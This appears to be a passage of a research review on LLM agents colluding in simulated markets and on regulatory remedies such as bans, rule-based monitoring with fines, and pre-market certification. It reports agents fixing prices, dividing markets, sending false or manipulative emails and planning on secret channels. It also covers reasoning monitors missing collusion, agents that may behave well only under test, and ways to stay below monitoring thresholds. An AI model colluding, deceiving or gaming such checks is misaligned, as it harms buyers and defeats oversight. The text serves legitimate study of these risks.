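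Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, likewise report that communication amplified the tendency of agents in a price-setting duopoly to hold prices above the competitive level. The agents did this without being instructed to, even when they could not send messages, which suggests that messages strengthen price collusion between language models but are not necessary for it.

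People may depend on communication more than language-model agents do. In *How much you talk matters*, Jun Yeong Lee (2020) put participants in groups of three, where the seller with the lowest price won the whole market. During ten rounds without communication, every group competed until profits were zero. The groups then played ten more rounds in which members could text each other, in some groups before every round. The first ten rounds gave each group its own baseline of zero profit, so any later rise in prices would be easy to see.

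Jun Yeong Lee's *Bertrand_AI* (2026) extends this experiment to language models. It contains the records of 240 groups. Half combine Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and half use three copies of Gemini. Each line-up was tested at six message frequencies, with 20 groups at each frequency. The dataset includes every message and a one-sentence reason for every price, so researchers could check whether agents kept their promises. Its published description covers the design but not the results.

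Messages may also help agents by making them more predictable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on simple two-player games in which each agent repeatedly chose between two actions. Agents changed their action 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them, and average payoffs were higher with messages in every game. Steadier play would help firms learn how their rival responds. But the agents mostly settled on the same action as each other, whereas dividing a market would require them to settle on different ones.

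### Emails between competing vending businesses

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses. Each simulation typically had four agents serving the same customers for a simulated year. They set prices, bought stock from outside suppliers, saw each other's prices and stock, and could send each other money or goods. Each agent started with $500 and was scored on its own profit. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited collusion. The machines sold several products, so agents could have divided the market by product.

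A language model labelled an email as explicit collusion if the sender proposed or accepted specific terms for what the businesses sold to customers. These terms include price floors, output limits, sales quotas, payments to leave a market, and the division of customers, products or territories. Hints without specific terms count as tacit collusion. Pooling orders to get a discount from a supplier does not count as collusion, because the agents are tiny buyers and customers lose nothing.

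The classifier flagged 12.6% of the emails as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening. About 65% of the flagged emails contained false factual claims. About 21% were collusive, or roughly 68 emails, which is 2.6% of the total and between three and four per simulated year. The true number may be higher, since the classifier caught only 57% of the problem emails in a small sample labelled by a researcher.

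Li and colleagues do not report how many of the collusive emails proposed market division or output quotas. The real example they print is a price proposal, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a competitor charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Their coding scheme has separate tags for market division and output restriction, so they could probably count these proposals.

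They also do not measure whether agents carried out their collusive agreements. They did check promises to send money or goods, and agents kept 57% of those made in flagged emails, compared with 32% in neutral ones. Agents therefore did act on some of what they wrote in flagged emails. But a promised transfer takes one action, while staying out of a market means giving up sales day after day, so the transfer results are weak evidence of whether agents would keep to a market division.

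Agents were also more likely to reply with a flagged email if they had recently received one from a competitor (odds ratio 1.65). This may partly reflect ordinary bargaining, because the classifier flags both a proposal to fix prices and an email accepting it. About 87% of all emails were neutral, and under 1% either rejected a proposal as anti-competitive or could not be classified.

Agents earned an average of $1,447 in the competitive simulation and $3,076 when they ran a similar business alone. Their emails may still have raised profits, because the competitive simulation introduced competitors and email at the same time. Isolating the effect of email would require a version with the same competitors and no email.

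### Plans that agents do not carry out

Agents can plan to collude and then fail to do it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this "collusion on paper" in *COLOSSEUM*. They gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and let some agents talk on a secret channel. They measured collusion in two ways. They had a language model read the conversations, and they used the agents' actions to compare how well the group did its task with how well it would have done without collusion. Agents that planned to collude in text often chose actions that were not collusive, so the two measures often gave different results.

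Nakamura and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the agents may coordinate badly, the collusive actions may be impossible, or safeguards may stop them. Their tasks differ importantly from a market, where competing firms are not supposed to cooperate at all. In these tasks, the agents are supposed to cooperate, and collusion means working against the group.

In a message from one of these secret channels, an agent tells its partner that it will take a poster-copying job because it has the right skills and a reasonable cost. It suggests that the partner take another job so that they cover more jobs without duplicating work. This is sensible teamwork in a shared task, but it would be a proposal to divide the market if the jobs were products and the agents were competitors. A model that has learned to divide work efficiently could make such a proposal without aiming to raise prices.

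In other settings, agents do act on their agreements. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a bluffing card game in which two players could use a private channel. They sent 1,869 messages in 31 games, some openly about targeting players outside their alliance. The study concludes that the pacts they made there changed how they played.

The difference may arise partly because some plans are harder to carry out than others. In the card game, a player can keep a pact by choosing whom to target. Dividing two products is closer to this case, because an agent keeps its promise by entering zero for the product it gave up. In the trading market, the agents first had to work out that smaller orders would raise their joint profit, and they mostly proposed larger ones. Restricting output in a shared market is closer to the trading market, since the agents have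 to find the right quantity before they can agree on it. If this explanation is right, messages would help language models divide markets more than they would help them restrict output.

### What a message changes in law

In the United States, an agreement between competitors to divide markets is generally illegal in itself. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972) to regional supermarket chains that had given each other exclusive territories for their shared brand. Companies that stay out of each other's markets without an agreement generally do not break this law, as the *Twombly* case mentioned earlier illustrates.

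European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, with limiting production and sharing markets among its examples. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, so an exchange of messages can matter even if neither firm formally accepts a deal.

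Li and colleagues point out that under both systems, competitors can break the law by making an agreement, even if they never carry it out. Messages can therefore matter legally even when economic measures show no collusion. The Qwen3-8B traders left a long record of proposals to act together, although they traded more aggressively than competitors would. The silent GPT-4.1 agents in Lin and colleagues' representative run divided two markets and raised prices, but left no communication that an authority could cite. An investigator looking for an agreement would find the traders more suspicious than the silent firms, whose higher prices would harm buyers.

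It is less clear how the law would treat two agents that reached a deal if neither company intended it or read the exchange. Investigators could at least examine the messages, as in the Turkish cement case.

An agreement can carry legal risk even when it is made for a good reason. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) considers whether AI companies could cooperate on safety, such as by agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead lists output restriction and market allocation among the antitrust concerns this cooperation could raise, and proposes new laws and guidance to provide legal certainty.

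### Switching messages off, on and off again

The two-product game would suit the missing experiment. Two agents could play 50 rounds in silence, 50 with messages and another 50 in silence. In the middle block, each agent could send a short message every round, which the other would read before the next round. The researcher would delete the advice that making none of a product may be justified, and only the messaging would change between blocks.

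The costs should vary between runs. Giving each firm a cost of 40 for a different product and 50 for the other would show what messages add when each firm already has a reason to specialise. Equal costs would show whether messages help the firms decide who gets which product. In a third version, one firm would make both products for 40 and the other would make both for 50, so a division of the products would be harder to negotiate.

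In that version, the lower-cost firm earns 2,178 at the Cournot-Nash equilibrium and the other earns 711. If each took one product and made the monopoly quantity for its own cost, the lower-cost firm would earn only 1,800 and its rival 1,250, so the lower-cost firm should refuse. If both firms kept selling both products and cut their output by 18%, they would earn 2,291 and 873, which is more than each earns at equilibrium. Talking should therefore lead these firms to restrict output rather than divide the products equally.

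The researcher would need both the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) and the consumer surplus ratio (CSR) to tell these outcomes apart.

*This reference's own calculations.*

| Costs | Outcome | HHI | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | Cournot-Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50 throughout | Shared markets, monopoly output | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 50 throughout | Divided markets, monopoly output | 1 | 0.56 |
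| 40 and 50, mirrored | Cournot-Nash equilibrium | 0.54 | 1 |
| 40 and 50, mirrored | Shared markets, output cut by 18% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 40 and 50, mirrored | Divided markets, monopoly output | 1 | 0.67 |
| One firm cheaper at both | Cournot-Nash equilibrium | 0.54 | 1 |
| One firm cheaper at both | Shared markets, output cut by 18% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| One firm cheaper at both | One product each, monopoly output | 1 | 0.57 |

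If HHI rose when messages began and CSR stayed near 1, the agents would be using messages to specialise without harming buyers overall. If CSR fell and HHI did not change, they would be restricting output in shared markets. If CSR fell and HHI rose, that would suggest they were dividing the markets in a way that hurts buyers.

The final silent block would show whether agents need to keep talking to maintain the division. If it survived, one conversation might be enough to set it up, and the agents could then maintain it by watching each other. If it collapsed, they would seem to need to keep confirming the agreement. The block should last well over 15 rounds, because the market history would otherwise still include rounds from when the agents could talk. The agents' notes could preserve the agreement for longer, so the notes should be erased in half the runs when messages stop.

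Some pairs should stay silent for all 150 rounds, because agents might divide the markets later without any help. In other pairs, the agents should be able to write messages that the program never delivers. If these pairs also changed their output, the channel's presence would be influencing them, as Agrawal and colleagues expected. The researcher could also randomise who writes first. Otherwise, two copies of the same model might both claim product A because it comes first in the prompt.

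Researchers should compare each promise with what the agent does next. If an agent writes that it will leave B, its output of B in the following round shows whether it did. Forcing one firm back into its old market during each block, as described earlier, would also show whether firms that have talked are more likely to retaliate.

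## Prohibitions, fines and competitive rivals as remedies

A regulator could tell agents not to divide markets, fine firms whose agents do so, or require some firms to use a program that competes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a ban and a system of fines in the two-product game with costs of 40 and 50. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are newer than the models Lin and colleagues used. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under every condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

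| | No remedy | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in the top tier | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average CV (Cournot-Nash: 0.27) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Average HHI (Cournot-Nash: 0.54) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Both firms' profit over the whole run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

*CV and HHI are this reference's conversions from the reported excesses.*

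The untreated runs address two doubts about the earlier experiments. The prompt that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues print omits the advice that making none of a product may be justified, yet their agents still specialised heavily, so specialisation does not require that advice. Pairs of different models also divided the markets about as much as pairs of the same model, with average tiers of 3.2 and 3.0 respectively, so the mirrored responses of identical models cannot be the whole explanation. The cost difference may matter more, since it gives each firm a reason to favour a different product whichever model runs it.

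### A ban in the prompt

The written ban barely changed the average, and its effect varied between pairings. The table shows each pairing's mean tier without a remedy and how much each remedy changed it.

| Pairing | Mean tier, no remedy | Change with written ban | Change with monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
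| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 Fast | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |

Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the markets more when the prompt forbade it, but the difference of 0.67 could easily be chance, because each cell has 15 runs and tiers vary by about one level between runs. Much of the improvement in Grok-4 Fast could easily be chance too.

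Some language-model agents respond to prohibitions, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues are too general when they conclude that prohibitions do not reliably bind agents optimising for profit. The price-setting GPT-5-mini agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* responded to a ban. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a ban led OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 to lower its average price from 1.55 to the equilibrium price of 1.47. A small DeepSeek model given the same instruction raised its price from 1.67 to 1.90 and earned less, which looks more like an error than disobedience.

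The ban in the quantity game was also hard to obey because its instructions on specialisation and profit conflicted. A clearer rule, which nobody has tested, would tell each agent not to stay out of a market where it could sell at a profit. When the firms have fully divided the markets, an agent following this rule would earn 200 more in the current round by entering, so the rule would not conflict with the agent's instruction to make money, at least in the short run.

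### How the system of fines worked

The monitoring system is an ordinary program that makes no calls to a language model. A public file lists every step it may take, and the system records each step in a log. It works as follows:

1. After each round, it checks four signals: both firms changing output sharply in the same direction, the firms' quantities of a product staying close together for several rounds, a high HHI, and a high CV.
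2. If the signals cross their thresholds, it opens a case and issues a warning, which costs nothing.
3. If the pattern continues, it fines the firm 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations. The minimum fine is 200.
4. If coordination persists for long enough, it suspends the firm, forcing its output to zero for a period such as five rounds.
5. A firm can earn a credit with two clean rounds and spend it to lower its fine by one level. It can hold up to three credits, which lose value over ten rounds, and it gets no relief while HHI is above 0.65.

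Before every decision, each agent reads a notice giving its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

Over the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the pattern had not lasted long enough. It acted in 81 of the runs, and the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. The mean tier fell in all six pairings.

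### How large a fine has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which sanctions deter collusion:

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that monitoring leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of the sanction to the firm, and Δπ is the firm's gain per round from colluding.

In the two-product game, a firm earns 1,800 under full division at monopoly output and 1,444 at the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, so Δπ is 356. A fine of 35% takes 630 of the 1,800. It deters the firm if the chance of paying it in any round is at least 356 ÷ 630, or about 56%. The chance must be at least about 26% for a 75% fine and 20% for a 100% fine.

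Delay makes deterrence harder. The condition counts the gain from one round, but the sanction may come only after several. If two firms collude for five rounds before the first fine, each has already gained 1,778. Even if a fine were certain, one equal to a full round's profit would then barely cancel that gain.

The condition also fails for collusion that the system cannot detect. In the earlier example where both firms keep their Cournot-Nash shares and cut output by 18%, the first signal might flag the initial cut. After that, all four signals would be the same as under competition because none of them measures total output, so p would be zero and no fine would be large enough.

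### Whether buyers gained

The fall in the collusion tier shows that firms spread their output more evenly, but not that buyers paid less. The system fines firms for high HHI and CV, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score its success with the same two measures. Firms under review also receive notices advising them to "diversify across commodities", and an agent that does so lowers its tier whatever happens to prices.

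The agents received fines, regular feedback and advice together, so the comparison with the written ban cannot show which of the three mattered. Sending some agents the same notices without deducting any money would help separate the effects.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report profits, but not prices, total output or consumer surplus. Their "profit excess" of 26.6 for the untreated runs compares the profit from a whole run, 79,829, with the Cournot-Nash profit from a single round, which is 2,889 for the two firms together. Dividing the first by the second gives 27.6, and subtracting 1 gives the reported figure. The figure is misleading because it seems to mean that the firms earned many times the competitive profit.

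The untreated firms therefore earned as much over the whole run as they would have in 27.6 rounds at the Cournot-Nash equilibrium. Whether that is a lot depends on the length of a run, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not state. They print a notice from round 25, so a run lasted at least that long.

| Rounds in a run | Untreated profit compared with Cournot-Nash |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% above |
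| 30 | 8% below |
| 50, as in Lin and colleagues' game | 45% below |

*This reference's own calculations.*

Unless the runs were shorter than 28 rounds, the untreated firms earned less on average than ordinary competitors would. They may have divided the markets and then overproduced, as Lin and colleagues' GPT-4o agents did, or lost money while experimenting in the early rounds. In either case, the high tiers would not be evidence that the firms profited from collusion.

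The profits under the fines are also hard to interpret because they appear to be reported net of fines. The system deducts fines from a firm's payoff, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the lower profits partly to sanctions. The two firms' combined profit was 13,014 lower per run than without a remedy. The system imposed 4.7 fines per run, so if the average fine was 1,000, fines would account for more than a third of that difference. The rest could reflect lower prices, but also suspensions or higher production costs.

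One printed notice suggests that the system sometimes fined firms that were not earning collusive profits. The notice, sent to a GPT-5 Mini firm, lists a penalty rate of 100% and a latest fine of 1,442. If that fine took the firm's entire profit for the round, the firm had earned almost exactly the Cournot-Nash profit of 1,444.

### Fining specialisation or fining high prices

Fines based on market shares can punish firms for producing efficiently. In the earlier example, each firm makes 73.3 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, so buyers pay the Cournot-Nash price and the firms save on costs. HHI is 1, so the system would treat this as market division. If fines pushed the firms back to the equilibrium, production would cost 533 more per round across the two markets, and buyers would gain nothing. If the firms had instead settled at 80 units of one product and 5 of the other,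 forcing them back to the equilibrium would raise the price from 57.5 to 63.3.

The thresholds suit only some markets. At the Cournot-Nash equilibrium with costs of 40 and 50, HHI is 0.54, below the limit of 0.65 for relief. If the more expensive product cost 60 to make, HHI would be 0.68 under ordinary competition, and competing firms could never qualify for relief. If costs were equal, two competing firms would make the same quantities round after round, which is the second of the system's four warning signs.

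Colluding firms could also stay just within the limit. If each took 77% of one market and 23% of the other, HHI would be 0.65. With 60 units of each product sold at a price of 70, each firm would keep about 60% of the gain from full collusion. The CV signal might catch them, depending on its threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. They also describe their setting as narrow, with only two firms, no contracts and no entry, and call for tests with more firms and with communication.

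A penalty based on the overcharge to buyers would avoid some of these problems. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tests one in a two-firm price-setting market, drawing on the economist Joseph Harrington's model of cartels. In that model, a fixed fine does not lower the price a cartel settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do.

The experiment keeps a running total of each firm's past overcharges. Every round, the program multiplies this total by a probability of detection, which rises with the market price, and subtracts the result as damages from the profit shown to the agent. The agents do not know the formula. The study compares these damages with a warning in the prompt and with a third seller that sets random prices around the old equilibrium. The table shows the results for the prompt that produced the highest prices without a remedy.

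| Remedy | Average price | Equilibrium price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Warning that authorities are monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Damages based on the overcharge | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 |

Damages brought the price close to the equilibrium while taking less than 5% of the firms' profit towards the end of the runs. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but it pushed prices below the equilibrium, and a regulator cannot easily create a new competitor. The study used one DeepSeek model and seven runs per condition, so this ranking of remedies is tentative.

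Small fines without a clear rule seem to do little. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a language model instructed to keep fines low set them. The fines took about 4% of profit in a two-firm market, and prices hardly changed. In a three-firm market, the average price was higher with fines than without them.

In the two-product game, if firms fully divided the market and produced the monopoly output, each would owe overcharge damages of 400 per round, or 6.67 on each of 60 units. Firms that specialised but still charged the competitive price of 63.3 would pay nothing. Collusion is worth 356, so single damages would deter it only if the chance of paying were at least 89%, while triple damages would require only a 30% chance. The drawback is that the regulator has to know what the competitive price would have been.

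### Making the largest firms compete

Deshpande and Jacobson tried a different remedy in their five-firm market. They replaced the GPT-4 agent running the largest firm, which has 35% of the market at equilibrium, with a best-response agent. In a second version they replaced the agents running the two largest firms, which together have 60% of the market. They ran each version three times for 300 rounds.

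Without regulation, average prices were 12% to 32% above the Cournot-Nash level. They fell when regulation made the largest firm play best responses, and came very close to equilibrium when it made the two largest do so. The remaining GPT-4 agents also moved their output towards equilibrium, and with two firms regulated, the smallest firm no longer produced far more than its equilibrium quantity. In a six-firm market, with two runs per version, regulating one firm kept prices within 5% of equilibrium.

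Much of this effect would occur even if the GPT-4 agents ignored the change. In the earlier example, the four larger firms cut output by a fifth, the smallest expands to 70 units, and the price is 20% above equilibrium. If only the largest firm switches to its best response, it raises output from 280 to 370 units and the price falls to 9% above equilibrium. If the two largest firms both switch, the price is only 3% above equilibrium, even though the other three have not changed their output. The experiment therefore shows that large firms can offset their rivals' output cuts by expanding, but it is weaker evidence that this leads the other agents to compete.

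Someone would have to require a firm to use a best-response agent. The agent needs its rivals' latest output, the demand curve and its own firm's costs. In the experiment, the program had the exact formulas, but a regulator would have to estimate demand and rely on the firm for its costs. An industry regulator that already audits costs might manage this, but a general competition authority would struggle.

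The firm would have a reason to overstate its unit cost. If the largest firm in the example reported a unit cost of 0.75 instead of 0.65, the program would make about 306 units rather than 370, and the price would be 17% above equilibrium instead of 9%. Deshpande and Jacobson accept that practical and legal limits could make the rule hard to enforce in changing markets.

A rival that worked out the rule could exploit it. Suppose a regulator requires firm 2 in the two-product game to always play its best response. Firm 1 could commit to 65 units of A and 35 of B, knowing that firm 2 would cut its own output in response. Firm 1's profit would rise from 1,444 to about 1,613, while firm 2 would lose more than a quarter of its profit by complying, ending up with 1,056. Buyers would benefit because both prices would drop.

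The remedy may also work less well when firms set prices rather than quantities, because a best-response agent then partly matches its rivals' price increases. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports that language models facing simple undercutting programs learned to set a high price that the programs then followed.

### Certifying agents before they enter a market

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring AI agents to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Regulators would assume that reasoning models collude, and companies would have to show that theirs do not.

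The proposal relies on behaviour because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what it is doing. To show this, the researchers found the 50 moments in simulated price competition that most increased a small DeepSeek model's expected profits, and the 50 that most reduced them. They then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it reasoned raised its average price to 1.77, and subtracting it lowered the price to 1.49, close to the equilibrium of 1.47. Another language model that read the reasoning judged collusion about equally likely throughout, at 32% to 34%.

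This was an artificial intervention, and the written reasoning was of some use for detecting collusion. A model scored the agents' reasoning for collusion on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.4 when the prompt openly told them to collude, compared with 3.4 under the ordinary prompt. But Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, also found across nine models that monitoring written reasoning is not enough to guard against collusion.

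The proposed tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them. They would measure prices and profits, and pair each agent with copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors. A certificate would cover one fixed prompt, and changing the prompt or retraining the model would void it. Regulators would have to choose between narrow certificates for a single product and region, which would be costly, and broad ones that might miss local problems.

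The proposal answers several objections:

- *The simulations are too simple.* The reply is that nobody can measure collusion precisely in a real market, where demand is unknown, and that real markets have stable competitors and predictable seasons that make coordination easier. They often have more firms too, however, and in the paper's own experiments the share of the possible collusive profit that agents captured fell from 44% with two firms to 15% with three.
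- *Tacit collusion is legal for people.* The reply is that the law tolerates it because people find it hard to sustain, and AI agents may not. This is a good reason to revisit the rule if the agents really do sustain it, but the experiments measure prices and profits, not whether rivals punish a firm that deviates.
- *Existing law is enough.* The reply is that courts look for evidence of an agreement, which silent agents never create, while punishing high prices alone would catch innocent firms. Certification faces a similar difficulty, since a test based on outcomes can also fail an agent that has done nothing wrong.
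- *Technical fixes or market pressure will solve the problem.* The reply is that collusion survived large random changes in demand, and that companies have little reason to reject software that raises their profits. The paper also argues that agents collude despite instructions not to, but its own GPT-5.4 agents stopped when told to.

Testing for market division would need more care than testing for high prices. Suppose the test's scripted rival makes 60 units of A and none of B. A competitive agent with costs of 50 for A and 40 for B would make 60 units of B. A test based only on B would wrongly fail this agent for being the only seller there. Output of A would distinguish competition from market division, because a competitive agent would enter with about 20 units and an agent respecting a division would stay out.

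An agent might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts. The proposal compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which polluted less in emissions tests than on the road. It suggests checking the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises a test, and then steering it to behave as it would in a real market. A company renting a model from another developer may not have the access this requires.
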